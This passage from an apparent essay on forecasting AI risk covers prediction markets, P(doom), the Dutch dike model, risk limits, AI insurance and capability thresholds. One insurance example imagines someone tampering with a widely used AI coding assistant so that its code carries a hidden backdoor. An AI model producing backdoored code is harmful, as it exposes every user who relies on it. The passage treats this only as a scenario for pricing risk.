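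Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of most AI forecasting, also prefer forecasts of milestones to estimates of the probability of extinction. A forecaster who has predicted several milestones well has given others a reason to trust the next prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor would like the questions to be closer to real life, such as how people's work changes when they use AI.

### Forecasts of AI disasters

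Forecasting platforms have asked about AI disasters for several years. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or cause $1 billion of damage before 2032. They gave a 25% chance for a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. If disasters occur at a constant rate, these probabilities imply about 0.23 and 0.04 disasters a year. The criteria excluded disasters that people ordered an AI system to cause and those due to human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. The second exclusion could be hard to apply because, after most accidents, someone will argue that the operator should have monitored the system more closely.

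On Manifold, the criteria for a $1 billion disaster counted each death as $10 million and excluded indirect losses such as a fall in a company's share price. Not every question about AI damage explicitly excluded such losses, which can far exceed $1 billion. In January 2025, the release of a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek wiped around $1 trillion off technology stocks.

None of these questions has reached its closing date, though a disaster could settle one early. We can learn little about a forecast's accuracy from a few years without a disaster. If the Metaculus rate of 0.23 a year was right, there was a 63% chance of two years without one.

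Some mistakes in forecasts can be found before the outcome is known. A disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so the first can't be more likely than the second. Yet Manifold users gave 56% to an AI disaster with at least 10,000 deaths before 2029 and 55% to one with at least 1,000. Few people had traded on those markets, and the gap is small, but at least one of the two numbers had to be wrong. The bigger problem may be how close the numbers were, since this implies that almost any AI disaster that killed 1,000 people would kill 10,000.

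Markets on extinction have another flaw, because nobody can collect winnings on a correct "yes". The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to avoid this with a market that cancels before the answer is known, so traders gain or lose only from changes in the price. It stood at 13% for extinction before 2030, while a similar ordinary market stood at 5%. The different incentives may explain part of that gap, though Yudkowsky's market could also have attracted people who share his pessimism.

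Small panels of forecasters can explain their forecasts more fully. Seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chances that various catastrophes would each kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. They used a model's estimate where a good model existed and combined their own judgements elsewhere.

Sempere (2026) reported that in April 2026, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that tracks global catastrophic risks, gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack would cause more than $15 billion of damage within a year. The question covers all cyberattacks, with or without AI. The forecasters cited three computer worms from the early 2000s as past cases. Three cases in about 25 years is a rate of 0.12 a year, which gives an 11% chance of at least one in any year. The forecasters seem to have stayed close to this historical rate even though AI was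 making attacks easier. They also gave a 5% chance of damage above $78 billion. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, the two forecasts imply an exponent α of ln(0.14/0.05) / ln(78/15), or about 0.62. The shape parameter ξ is 1/α, or about 1.6, close to the 1.8 estimated for the costs of nuclear accidents.

The question closes in April 2027, and the outcome will be only weak evidence of who was right. Individual forecasts ranged from 5% to 25%. If there is no such attack, the odds favouring the 5% forecast over the 25% forecast will rise by a factor of only 1.27. If there is one, the odds will shift by a factor of five towards the 25% forecast.

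### Do probabilities of extinction mean anything?

Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) reports that the chance of AI wiping out humanity, often called P(doom), became a mainstream topic in September 2026, after current and former Anthropic employees said they believed the danger was real. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of this chance. In their view, a forecaster has only a few ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and none of them works for extinction.

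- *Induction* uses the frequency of similar past events. Car insurers have millions of similar drivers, but there is nothing similar to extinction by AI.
- *Deduction* uses a trusted model of how the event would happen. Nobody has one for how AI and its governance will develop.
- *Subjective judgement* is all that is left, and the results vary enormously. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and few participants changed their minds.
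- *Track records* can't identify whom to trust, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and because scores hardly punish people who overestimate tiny risks.

A thought experiment supports the last point. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes about a hundred million forecasts to identify the better forecaster with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

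They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to start forecasting it, and under the logarithmic score a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong can never recover, so it is safer to guess high. This scoring incentive runs counter to Sempere's point about forecasters who say "almost never". Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether forecasters care more about their expected score or about how their record looks in the next few years.

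#### What this means for return periods

Very little of the argument applies to common incidents. With hundreds of similar cases a year, forecasters can extrapolate from past cases, and about a month of new data can show that a forecast is wrong by a factor of two.

Much more of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies to estimates for an AI accident with a return period of 50 or 100 years. Past cases exist only for smaller AI incidents or for other technologies, and checking the estimate would take centuries. Narayanan and Kapoor accept one such estimate, the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from their sizes to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to work out how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Estimating λ(s) from smaller events follows the same procedure, but for AI the record of severities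 is poor, the rate keeps changing, and no physical law connects a chatbot's bad advice with a power grid failure. A return period for severe AI harm therefore has a better basis than P(doom) but a much worse one than the asteroid estimate.

The strength of the argument is also a matter of degree, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Tetlock thinks even events that seem unique, such as a country leaving the euro, belong to useful classes like failed negotiations. Severe AI accidents should be easier to classify, because hospitals, power grids and banks have all failed before for other reasons.

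The thought experiment is less damaging than it seems. It needs so many forecasts because the two people answer different questions, 99% of which aren't about rare events. If both instead answered the same questions, all with true probabilities between 0 and 1%, the expected log-likelihood ratio would be about 0.0025 per question. About 1,200 questions (3/0.0025) would then be enough for odds of 20 to 1, provided the events were independent. That is still a lot, but a group that asked about rare failures separately for each industry and country could collect 1,200 answers in a few years, while no group could collect a hundred million.

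Forecasts are also hard to check when people act on them. If a high estimate leads a company to add safeguards and the accident never happens, the estimate will look wrong. Sempere notes that forecasters could instead ask about the risk if nobody acts, but then nobody can ever settle the question. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought this problem was worse for AI than for climate change, where it is at least clear what doing nothing would mean. AI companies make their products more controllable as part of ordinary development, so there is no obvious baseline without safeguards. Incident rates are less affected, because forecasters can compare firms that adopted a safeguard with firms that didn't.

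Another reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their view that restricting AI is unnecessary. They answer that whoever wants to limit people's freedom has to justify it, and that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader wanted the policies to help if the risk is high, too. Better forecasts alone can't settle this dispute, because it is about who should bear the consequences of being wrong.

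## Which kind of forecast helps a decision

A good forecast can show whether a precaution is worth taking. For some precautions, this depends on how often the harm occurs, and for others on how soon a new danger could arrive.

### How high to build a dike

On 1 February 1953 the sea flooded the southwestern Netherlands, killing over 1,800 people and causing 1.5 to 2 billion guilders of damage. The government's Delta Commission asked mathematicians in Amsterdam how high the new dikes should be. Van Dantzig published their answer in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), and it became the classic example of a decision based on frequencies.

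Until a few decades earlier, Dutch engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. In 1939 the engineer Pieter Wemelsfelder plotted how often high tides at Hook of Holland had exceeded each level between 1888 and 1937. On a logarithmic scale, the frequencies followed an almost straight line:

p(h) = c × e^(−αh)

Here p(h) is the chance that the sea rises above height h in a given year. Every extra 21 centimetres or so of height halved that chance, but there was no sign of a maximum height. No dike could be completely safe, so the Dutch had to decide how much risk to accept.

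Van Dantzig proposed minimising the cost of the dike plus the expected cost of all future floods. Suppose the current dikes have a yearly chance p₀ of failing, and a failure destroys goods worth V. Raising the dikes by X metres costs k per metre, and r is the interest rate minus economic growth. Apart from fixed costs, the total is

kX + p₀ × e^(−αX) × V / r

The second term is the sum of money that, if invested today, would cover expected flood losses for ever. The total is lowest when one more centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as the losses it prevents, which gives

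X = (1/α) × ln(α p₀ V / (r k))

Van Dantzig's cautious values for central Holland were a 0.38% yearly chance of a flood with 4.25-metre dikes, goods worth 10 billion guilders, a cost of 42 million guilders per metre, an α of 2.6 and an r of 2%. The table shows the formula's results for each extra metre.

| Extra metre | Cost (million guilders) | Flood losses it prevents (million guilders) |
|---|---|---|
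| First | 42 | 1,759 |
| Second | 42 | 131 |
| Third | 42 | 10 |

The best increase is 1.83 metres, which gives a height of about 6.1 metres. Van Dantzig's full calculation also allowed for the dikes sinking relative to the sea, and doubled V to account for deaths and other losses that are hard to price. With the most pessimistic value for every input, the answer was 6.73 metres. Van Dantzig thought that combination was too pessimistic and settled on roughly 6 metres.

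The inputs don't include the date of the next flood. If the yearly chance of a flood stays the same, or changes as slowly as the land sinks, the best height is the same whether the flood comes in 1960 or 2060.

The inputs also don't need to be very accurate. Doubling the value of the goods, or the estimated chance of a flood, adds only 27 centimetres to the best dike height. But this depends on the chance of a flood falling exponentially with its height. An insurer's reserves work much like a dike, and if losses have a heavy tail with a shape parameter of 0.8, the insurer needs about six times the reserves to make running out ten times less likely.

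#### What the calculation left out

Van Dantzig acknowledged the method's limits. Doubling the material losses of 1953 to account for the dead would value each life at about a million guilders (the paper gives 100,000, apparently by mistake). He considered even 100,000 far too high as a general rule, but any figure that seemed acceptable would add little to the calculated height of the dike. He therefore concluded that the choice of multiplier belonged to "the responsible authorities" rather than scientists.

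The method also assumed that the Dutch would repair a broken dike within a year. A large enough flood could leave the country without the resources to reclaim the land, and van Dantzig could not estimate the chance of such a flood or the loss it would cause.

Later economists corrected another part of the model. Van Dantzig's solution returns the yearly chance of flooding to the same level after each investment. Eijgenraam points out in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* that floods destroy more as the economy grows, so the Dutch should limit the expected yearly loss instead, which requires the chance of a flood to fall over time. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* uses a corrected model to schedule periodic dike improvements and bases protection standards on that schedule.

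### Limits on how often an accident may happen

The Delta Commission recommended that central Holland's defences withstand a sea level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in a year. Regulators of other dangerous technologies use similar limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares reactors with a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

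A limit like this lets a regulator judge a design before anyone has been hurt, and it leaves engineers free to choose how to meet it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed similar limits for AI in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A company might decide, for example, that its model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack that costs over a certain amount. But because such risks are so hard to estimate, the three advised companies to base most decisions on whether a model's capabilities pass certain thresholds, and to use the risk limits to choose those thresholds.

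Copying aviation's number would also cause problems. By the rule of three, a developer would need three billion hours of agent use without a catastrophe to show that the rate was below one in a billion per hour. If companies ran agents for ten billion hours a year, a system that exactly met the limit would still cause ten catastrophes a year on average. Eijgenraam's correction applies here too, since a limit on expected yearly losses would require a lower hourly rate as use grew.

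### Insurers need rates now

Insurers can't wait for better data, because many already cover AI without pricing the risk. Trout and colleagues call this *silent coverage*, meaning that a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. According to *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* in Insurance Business, this exposure is concentrated in policies for cyber losses, general liability, technology errors and claims against company directors.

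Many insurers are responding by removing the cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 US insurance groups have filed to exclude AI from their policies and that state regulators approved over 80% of requests. Most of the filings use standard wording that became available in January 2026. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, drafted its own exclusion for any "actual or alleged" use of AI, so a customer could lose cover just because someone suing it mentioned AI. AIG, however, obtained the right to use an exclusion but said it had no current plans to do so.

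Customers may not notice when insurers add AI exclusions to their policies. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that most companies haven't bought AI insurance and that many have lost cover they used to have. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a warning from John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

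A small market for dedicated AI policies is also growing. Munich Re agrees a target error rate with a customer and pays out if the AI system exceeds it, so the payout depends directly on a measured rate. Armilla AI offers cover of up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. These limits are far below the largest claims. CSIS notes that OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

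That settlement also shows why insurers find AI risks hard to price. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars when its chatbot gave a customer false information. Averaging a few claims that differ so much in size does little to predict the next one. Insurers also can't see how a customer uses AI, and they fear that a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

### A portfolio that is half priceable

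The reinsurer Gen Re uses an invented insurer to illustrate the problem. The insurer has sold 10,000 cyber policies. Each costs $15,000 a year and pays up to $2 million, so the insurer collects $150 million a year in premiums.

Each year, about 2% of the insurer's customers, or 200, file a claim for an ordinary incident such as ransomware on one company's network. At an average of $250,000 each, these claims cost $50 million. The insurer can set a price because it has years of records to support both the claim rate and the average cost.

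Suppose 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and somebody tampers with its model so that the code it writes contains a hidden backdoor. If attackers use the backdoor against all of them at once, the insurer could owe 4,000 × $2 million, or $8 billion. No insurer has a record of such an event. Gen Re believes the probability can't be estimated at all, so any figure from a risk model would only reflect the model's assumptions.

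Gen Re's solution is to limit the payout in the contract. If each policy pays no more than $100,000 for a failure in shared software, the most the insurer can owe is $400 million, or 267% of its yearly premiums. The insurer can calculate this maximum without estimating any probability, but it has to know how many customers depend on each supplier. Without that information, it has to assume a maximum of $1 billion, because all 10,000 customers might use the same product.

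The table shows how much the unknown probability matters with and without the cap.

| Yearly chance of the backdoor attack | Expected yearly loss without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $8 million | $0.4 million |
| 1% | $80 million | $4 million |
| 5% | $400 million | $20 million |

Without the cap, the price depends mainly on a number that nobody has. The cap means the insurer could get that number wrong by a factor of 50 and still profit in most years, but it doesn't make the attack any less likely or harmful. If every customer lost $2 million, together they would have to bear $7.6 billion themselves.

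#### The actuaries' reply

Others think insurers can manage with the tools they have. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that cyber insurance developed before there were long claims records. Insurers used scenarios, catastrophe models and reinsurance, and tracked how many customers a single event could affect. On this view, an insurer can sell limited AI cover now and improve its loss exceedance curves as claims arrive. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect worries about whether AI is insurable to prove exaggerated or unwarranted, partly because insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies.

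*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which models AI subscriptions as a kind of insurance, calls the methods for modeling correlated losses "mature". An actuary can calculate a probable maximum loss or model how often many customers suffer large losses together. But the paper says nobody has enough data on AI catastrophes to set the models' most important parameter, so the only option is to borrow a number from cloud outages and similar events. Gen Re makes a similar argument, but it and the paper disagree about whether a borrowed number is good enough to use in a price.

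The Actuary's *Insights* is more sceptical, because generative AI can cause losses in ways that nobody foresaw. Cyber insurance is a mixed precedent. It took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that found it did little to make customers more secure. The actuaries are probably right that insurers can sell useful cover for ordinary AI failures, but their tools don't remove the need for a cap on the largest ones.

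### Reports, backstops and bonds

CSIS recommends starting with better data. It wants a US standards agency to run a voluntary, anonymous incident database modelled on the one for aviation, where pilots report near misses in exchange for some protection from punishment. It also proposes a separate legal duty to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Existing reporting laws mostly cover frontier developers, so they miss many of the ordinary failures that insurers need to price.

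For the largest losses, CSIS and Trout and colleagues both use the US system for nuclear accidents as a model. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays up to about $13 billion more, and the government is the backstop for losses beyond that. The industry therefore still has a strong reason to prevent accidents. But there are only about a hundred US reactors, all in known places, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. CSIS therefore wants Congress to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe, and to withhold public money until there are enough data to set the thresholds.

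*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, in which an AI developer pays investors a yearly fee while the investors' money sits in a separate fund. If a defined catastrophe happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money.

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year. If every payout emptied the fund, that would mean one catastrophe in 50 years. Investors want extra return for a risk they can't model well, so Reti and Weil add four to six times the expected loss, for a total fee of 10% to 14%. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could then support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. That is at most a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement, though Reti and Weil think the market could grow to several billion dollars.

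The 2% is an assumption, and the bond market might not produce a better estimate. Reti and Weil suggest that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would be a sign that the risk was higher than people thought. But investors might also stay away because they didn't understand the trigger, or because an AI disaster would also reduce the value of their technology shares. Trout and colleagues point out that developers know far more about the risk than investors do, so somebody would still have to do the expensive work of estimating it.

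### The case for dates

People who prefer dated forecasts argue that preparation takes time. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its rules for most high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027, after a delay that lawmakers agreed in 2026. Connecticut has passed a law to license independent organisations that verify AI systems, and a trial of the scheme begins in July 2027. Security improvements and safety research can also take years. A government that starts preparing only when incidents become common may finish too late.

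The insurance market after the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows the harm that late preparation can do. Insurers had covered terrorism without pricing it, and afterwards they hurried to exclude it. Builders could no longer get the insurance that their loans required, which halted major construction projects. Congress created a public backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002. For this reason, Trout and colleagues want governments and insurers to plan for an AI catastrophe before it happens.

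Supporters of dated forecasts also argue that a return period is useless for a catastrophe that ends human civilisation, since nobody would be left to experience a second one. Van Dantzig's method doesn't suit such an event either, because it adds up losses from a long series of floods and repairs. A yearly probability still makes sense for an event that can happen only once, but no insurer could cover the loss from one year's premiums, and no forecaster could use the event to improve later forecasts.

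#### Which date?

Forecasters usually emphasise the median, the date by which a milestone is as likely as not. Greg_Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, argues that the deadline for preventing a catastrophe should be the date by which the chance of AGI reaches 10%. Adapting an analogy from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Colbourn argues that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, nobody would plan around the year when the chance reached 50%. Colbourn put the 10% date for AGI in 2026 and called for a global treaty to ban superintelligent AI.

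Readers objected to the numbers. One noted that the forecasts behind the 10% defined AGI through tests, such as school maths questions and a video game, which a system could pass without being dangerous. Another thought the chance of AGI that year and the chance of disaster if it came were each below 10%.

Colbourn's broader point survives these objections, but there is nothing special about 10%. Suppose preparation costs C, and waiting until the milestone arrives would cause extra losses of L. Preparing early wastes C if the milestone never comes, while waiting loses L if it does. If p is the chance that it comes, preparing early is better when

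p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

The median is the right date only if L equals C. If the loss from waiting would be nine times the cost of preparing, the right date is the 10% date, and if it would be 99 times the cost, the right date is the 1% date. The 10% date could therefore be much too late for a cheap precaution against a terrible outcome. Preparation should begin early enough to be finished by the chosen date.

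#### Decisions triggered by capabilities

AI developers already tie some decisions to milestones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain capabilities, such as being able to seriously help someone make a biological weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached such a threshold. In April 2026 it limited access to its Mythos model, which could find software vulnerabilities far faster than people can.

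A developer can use a capability threshold without predicting exactly when a model will reach it, because the developer can test each model. But it still needs a forecast to have the safeguards ready in time. If security against a well-funded spy agency takes two years to build, and the developer starts building it only when a test detects the dangerous capability, the security will be at least two years late.

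### Matching the forecast to the decision

Most decisions about AI risk need some information about both rates and dates, but usually one matters much more.

| Decision | Most useful forecast |
|---|---|
| How much to charge for insurance | Rate, severity and exposure over the next year |
| How many people to hire to respond to incidents | Rate, and how much incidents cluster |
| Whether to add a safeguard to a system in use | Harm per exposure with and without it |
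| When to start on a law, a backstop or long research | Early part of the range of dates |
| Whether to build or release a system that could do irreversible harm | Chance that it has the dangerous capability, and chance of disaster if it does |

Staffing decisions require a forecast of how much the number of incidents varies, as well as an accurate average. A team that expects ten independent incidents a week needs to be able to handle 15 to cope in 95% of weeks, and more if incidents cluster. The date of AGI hardly matters to a manager planning next month's shifts. A long record of small incidents may be almost irrelevant to an irreversible decision, because that decision depends on something that has never happened.

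In this invented example, a forecast of a rate and a forecast of a date lead to different actions. A power company uses AI agents to schedule repairs. The agents cause 50 minor incidents a year, each costing $200,000. The company could pay $2 million a year for human checks that would prevent half of these incidents. It could also spend $30 million on a backup control room, which would take three years to build and would prevent a blackout costing $1 billion. With today's agents, such a blackout has a 0.1% chance each year.

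Going by today's rates, the company should pay for the checks, which save $5 million a year. It should not build the control room, which would save an average of $1 million a year and take 30 years after completion to pay for itself.

Now suppose forecasters see a 40% chance that agents able to run the whole grid unsupervised will arrive between three and ten years from now, and otherwise not until much later. The company expects to use them as soon as they exist, and they would raise the chance of a blackout to 5% a year. If it starts building a backup only when they arrive, it will go three years without one, with expected losses of 3 × 5% × $1 billion, or $150 million. The table leaves out the small risk from today's agents.

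| | Cost if the new agents arrive (40%) | Cost if they don't (60%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Wait for the agents | $180 million | 0 | $72 million |

The company should therefore start building now, even though the agents will probably not arrive within ten years. Any chance above one in six that they arrive by then would justify starting. The forecast of dates doesn't affect the decision about human checks, because the checks pay for themselves in the first year.

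The date alone doesn't justify the control room either. If the new agents raised the yearly chance of a blackout to only 0.5%, waiting would have an expected cost of $18 million and be the better choice. The company could also delay using the agents until the room was ready, and lose the money they would have saved in the meantime.

Early warning would also help, but only if it came early enough. With two years' notice of the new agents, the company would have no backup for one year, and waiting would cost an expected $32 million, slightly more than building now. With three years' notice, it could safely wait, at an expected cost of $12 million.
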